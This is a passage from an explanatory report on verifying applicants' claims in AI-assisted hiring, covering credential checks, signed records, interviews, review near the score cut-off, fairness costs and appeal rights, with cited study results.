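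False alarms also accumulate as an employer adds checks. If an employer uses five independent checks that each wrongly flag 2% of honest applicants, about 10% of honest applicants (1 − 0.98⁵) will be flagged at least once. The employer should therefore ask a flagged applicant about the problem rather than reject them automatically.

### Records that someone else keeps

An employer can catch the invented project only by asking someone other than the applicant. Universities and former employers can expose invented degrees, invented jobs and stretched dates, but they seldom have records of skills, so most exaggeration of skills goes undetected.

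Checks take money and time, so employers tend to leave them until late in the process. If a check cost $20, checking all 1,000 applicants would cost $20,000, while checking a shortlist of 20 would cost $400. But by the time an employer checks the shortlist, a liar may already have taken an honest applicant's place on it. The employer can partly fix this by replacing anyone who fails a check with the next applicant in the ranking.

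Generative AI makes it easier to forge a convincing certificate or reference letter. Employers should therefore check with the university or company directly, using contact details they find themselves, instead of relying on a document or phone number from the applicant.

A digitally signed credential lets an employer check a record without the phone call, and each check costs almost nothing once the system is in place. The university creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key and the text of the record to compute a signature, and the employer's software uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the record. If anyone changes "2.1" to "4.0" in the record, the test fails.

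A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key issued that exact record, but not that the issuer has decent standards. A worthless online school can sign its certificates too. The employer also has to confirm that the applicant is the person named in the record. A chatbot can't realistically forge a sound signature, but it can help someone pass an unsupervised online course and earn a genuine certificate that doesn't prove much.

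Public work is another source of evidence in some fields. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (2025) describes GitMeter, a tool that follows links from a resume to GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and analyzes the person's contributions. This helps programmers who work in public, but not the purchasing assistant, whose queries belong to the hospital. Published code may also have come from a chatbot.

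In *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025) combined evidence scoring with searches of LinkedIn, GitHub and other public pages, and tested the system on 64 real applicants for a programming job. The system chose 16 of the 21 people an experienced recruiter would have interviewed, plus two others. A less experienced recruiter chose 14 of the 21, plus three others.

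The paper concludes that the system outperformed the professional recruiter. That can be true only of its speed and cost, because its accuracy was measured against the recruiter's decisions. The researchers also did not test the public searches separately, so the searches may have contributed nothing. A LinkedIn profile is weak confirmation of an applicant's claims, since the applicant wrote it.

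### Tests and interviews

Testing a skill directly can reveal what a record check misses. Researchers usually judge such tests by the correlation between people's results and their later job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalyzed decades of these studies. They estimated a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers against a fixed guide. They estimated 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do a small piece of the job.

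| Check | What it can establish | Main cost | Correlation with job performance | How AI weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree or employment check | That a degree, job or date is real | A fee and a wait for each person | Depends on how much the degree or job matters | Easier forgery, if the employer accepts documents from the applicant |
| Signed credential | That an issuer made this record | Low per check, but the issuer must take part | Depends on the credential | Help with unsupervised courses |
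| Work sample | That the applicant can do a typical task | Time to set, complete and mark it | 0.33 | A chatbot may do the task |
| Job-knowledge test | That the applicant knows the subject | Writing good questions and replacing leaked ones | 0.40 | A chatbot may supply the answers |
| Structured interview | How the applicant explains and reasons about past or imagined work | Trained interviewers and an hour or so per person | 0.42 | Rehearsed stories and live prompting |

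These estimates come from studies that predate ChatGPT, so they can't be expected to hold for a test that applicants take at home with a chatbot open. Supervising the test restores much of its value but costs more. For some jobs, the employer could instead allow AI and set a harder task, since the person hired will have the same tools at work. For example, the employer could ask an analyst to find the mistake in a set of figures and defend the answer in conversation.

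The largest trial of an alternative to resume screening used AI-conducted interviews. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly divided about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job into two groups. In one group, software scored resumes by keywords and recruiters chose from the results. The other group was invited to a structured video interview of 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task, and recruiters chose from the AI's reports. Human interviewers then interviewed 35 people from each group without knowing which group they came from.

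In the AI-interview group, 54% passed, compared with 34% in the resume group. With only 70 people, the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43. The result is promising but could be due to chance. Passing another interview also doesn't show that someone will do the job well. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the interview software.

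In the trial, the keyword software gave the maximum score of 100 to about 1,400 people in the resume group, or roughly one in eight. It could not rank these people against one another, so some further test was necessary.

Aka and colleagues also compared 720 applicants' claims to three required skills with their interview results. The AI rated 21% of the applicants "not familiar" with at least one skill they had claimed, and 5% had claimed all three and were rated "not familiar" with each. Some of these people may have had the skill but interviewed badly, so the 21% may include people who didn't lie. The figure is still close to the 24% of candidates who claimed invented experience in the study by Levashina and colleagues.

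Collecting this information took a lot of the applicants' time. Of the 23,000 people invited, about 5,560 completed the interview and 286 met the standard. The interviews took 35 minutes each, or more than 3,200 hours in total, and led to another interview for 35 applicants. The researchers found little sign that the AI interview drove away better applicants, but an employer that adds half an hour of work for everyone should expect many to drop out.

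Cheating was a problem even here. To pass, applicants needed a high enough score from another model that estimated how likely they were to be honest. Recruiters then removed applicants they saw using other devices or browser tabs. Either step could exclude an honest applicant who looked away from the screen to think.

An interview can also correct a claim without treating the applicant as a liar. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that updates its scores after each answer. In one example, a resume claimed that a fraud-detection model had gone into use, but when asked, the applicant explained that a reorganization had prevented this. The system removed the credit for that project but did not count the answer against the applicant's ability, since the cause was outside their control.

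This works only if the interviewer checks whether the claim is true. Takano warns that an invented certificate on a resume can become the premise of the interview questions, so everyone involved treats it as fact. "Tell me about a time you got data out of a database" is a better question than "How did your SQL certificate help you?" because the applicant has to supply the details.

### Human review near the cut-off

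Employers can also have recruiters read the applications that score near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 70 and single scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier example. An applicant who would average 72 over many runs has about a one-in-three chance of scoring below 70 on any one run, but less than a 1% chance of scoring below 60. If a recruiter reads every application that scores between 60 and 70, almost no such applicant will miss out because of random variation.

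This protects honest applicants but does little to catch those who lie successfully, because they tend to score above the band. The exaggerated resume in the earlier example scored 78. Employers should therefore have people read applications below the cut-off to find applicants the screener underrated, and use outside checks above it to find those whose false claims raised their scores.

Using a model's apparent uncertainty to choose cases for review, without first testing how well it works, would be a mistake. Roy used a statistical estimate of uncertainty to decide which of a small model's judgments a larger model should check. The two models disagreed on 16% of the selected judgments and 19% of the rest, so picking at random would have worked about as well.

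Human review also achieves little if the reviewer copies the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to choose three of five applicants for interview. Each person did this up to four times: once with no recommendations, once with balanced recommendations from a simulated AI, and twice with recommendations that favored one racial group. People chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones, but chose the favored group up to 90% of the time when the recommendations were biased.

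The applicants had work histories of similar quality, so nobody had to pick an obviously worse candidate to follow the AI. People might resist more if the AI recommended a resume full of repeated keywords, but a well-written lie would have no such visible sign. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, and in some conditions people who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them.

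A simple precaution is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the score. People chose equally when they had no recommendations, which supports this precaution, although Wilson and colleagues did not test it on inflated applications. Reviewers also need the original resume, the passages used to assign each label, a specific question to answer, and the authority to overrule the screener. Roy and colleagues recommend much the same, but note that nobody knows yet whether such records help people catch mistakes.

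*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI assessments. A human reviewer is still useful as a second opinion because they can make different errors from the screener, but this benefit is lost if they start from the screener's answer.

### Who loses when an employer demands evidence

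Requiring a description of every skill penalizes people who write tersely. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 applicants know SQL. If a fifth of those 300 list it without describing how they used it, the rule above gives 60 qualified people 2 points instead of 10. It also takes 8 points each from the 140 who list SQL without knowing it. That trade-off may be fair at first, but if the 140 learn to describe invented work, they will regain their points and only the 60 honest applicants will still be penalized.

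The employer can avoid much of this by asking every applicant for the evidence it intends to score. An application form could ask, for example, "Describe one task for which you used SQL". This would make the scoring fairer, because terse applicants would know that a list of skills is not enough. It would not make the scoring much harder to deceive, because dishonest applicants can answer with a chatbot's help.

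Other checks hurt applicants with thin records. Filatova and colleagues' system subtracts points for long employment gaps, vague phrasing, several jobs at once, signs of AI-written text and a lack of public evidence. Someone who cared for a parent, worked two part-time jobs and keeps no social media accounts would lose points three times without saying anything false. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that automated screening also penalizes people from non-traditional backgrounds and regions with different resume customs, though they do not measure how much.

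Verification has similar gaps. A university may have closed or lost its files in a war, a small employer may have gone out of business, and a record may be under a former name. A failed check in these cases does not show that the claim is false. The employer should record the result as "not confirmed" and offer the applicant another way to show the skill, such as a supervised work sample.

### Notice and appeal

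Applicants can correct a mistake only if they know about it. An overall score of 64 doesn't show them what to dispute, so a useful notice would state which requirements the screener marked as unmet, which passages it relied on, and whether any check raised a flag. Scoring by requirement makes this practical because the employer already has the information.

The purchasing assistant might get a notice that the resume shows two years' experience when the true figure is three. The parser may have skipped a job in the sidebar, which a person could confirm in a minute. An appeal can also fix a wrong release date, a mismatched name or a skill described in unusual words. It won't help an applicant who ranked lower because of someone else's inflated application, since the applicant's own file contains no error to correct.

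A dishonest applicant can use the same notice to decide what to invent. An applicant who reads "No dated job describes SQL" can add a false paragraph about SQL. An employer can limit this by correcting its own errors freely but asking for outside evidence, or a short test, before it gives credit for anything new.

The law already provides some of this. In the United States, before an employer rejects someone because of a report from a background-check company, it must give the person a copy, and the person can dispute errors with the company. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell applicants in advance that they use an automated tool, but gives no right of appeal. European Union data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. Where it allows them on the basis of consent or a contract, people can generally ask for human review and contest the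 result.

These rights only help people who use them, and many rejected applicants will not bother or will assume the decision was right. An employer can find some of the errors by having a recruiter read a random sample of rejected applications each month without seeing the scores. If the recruiter would have interviewed 3 of 100 sampled applicants, and the employer rejects 900 people for a typical job, about 27 of those 900 may have deserved an interview. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 77.
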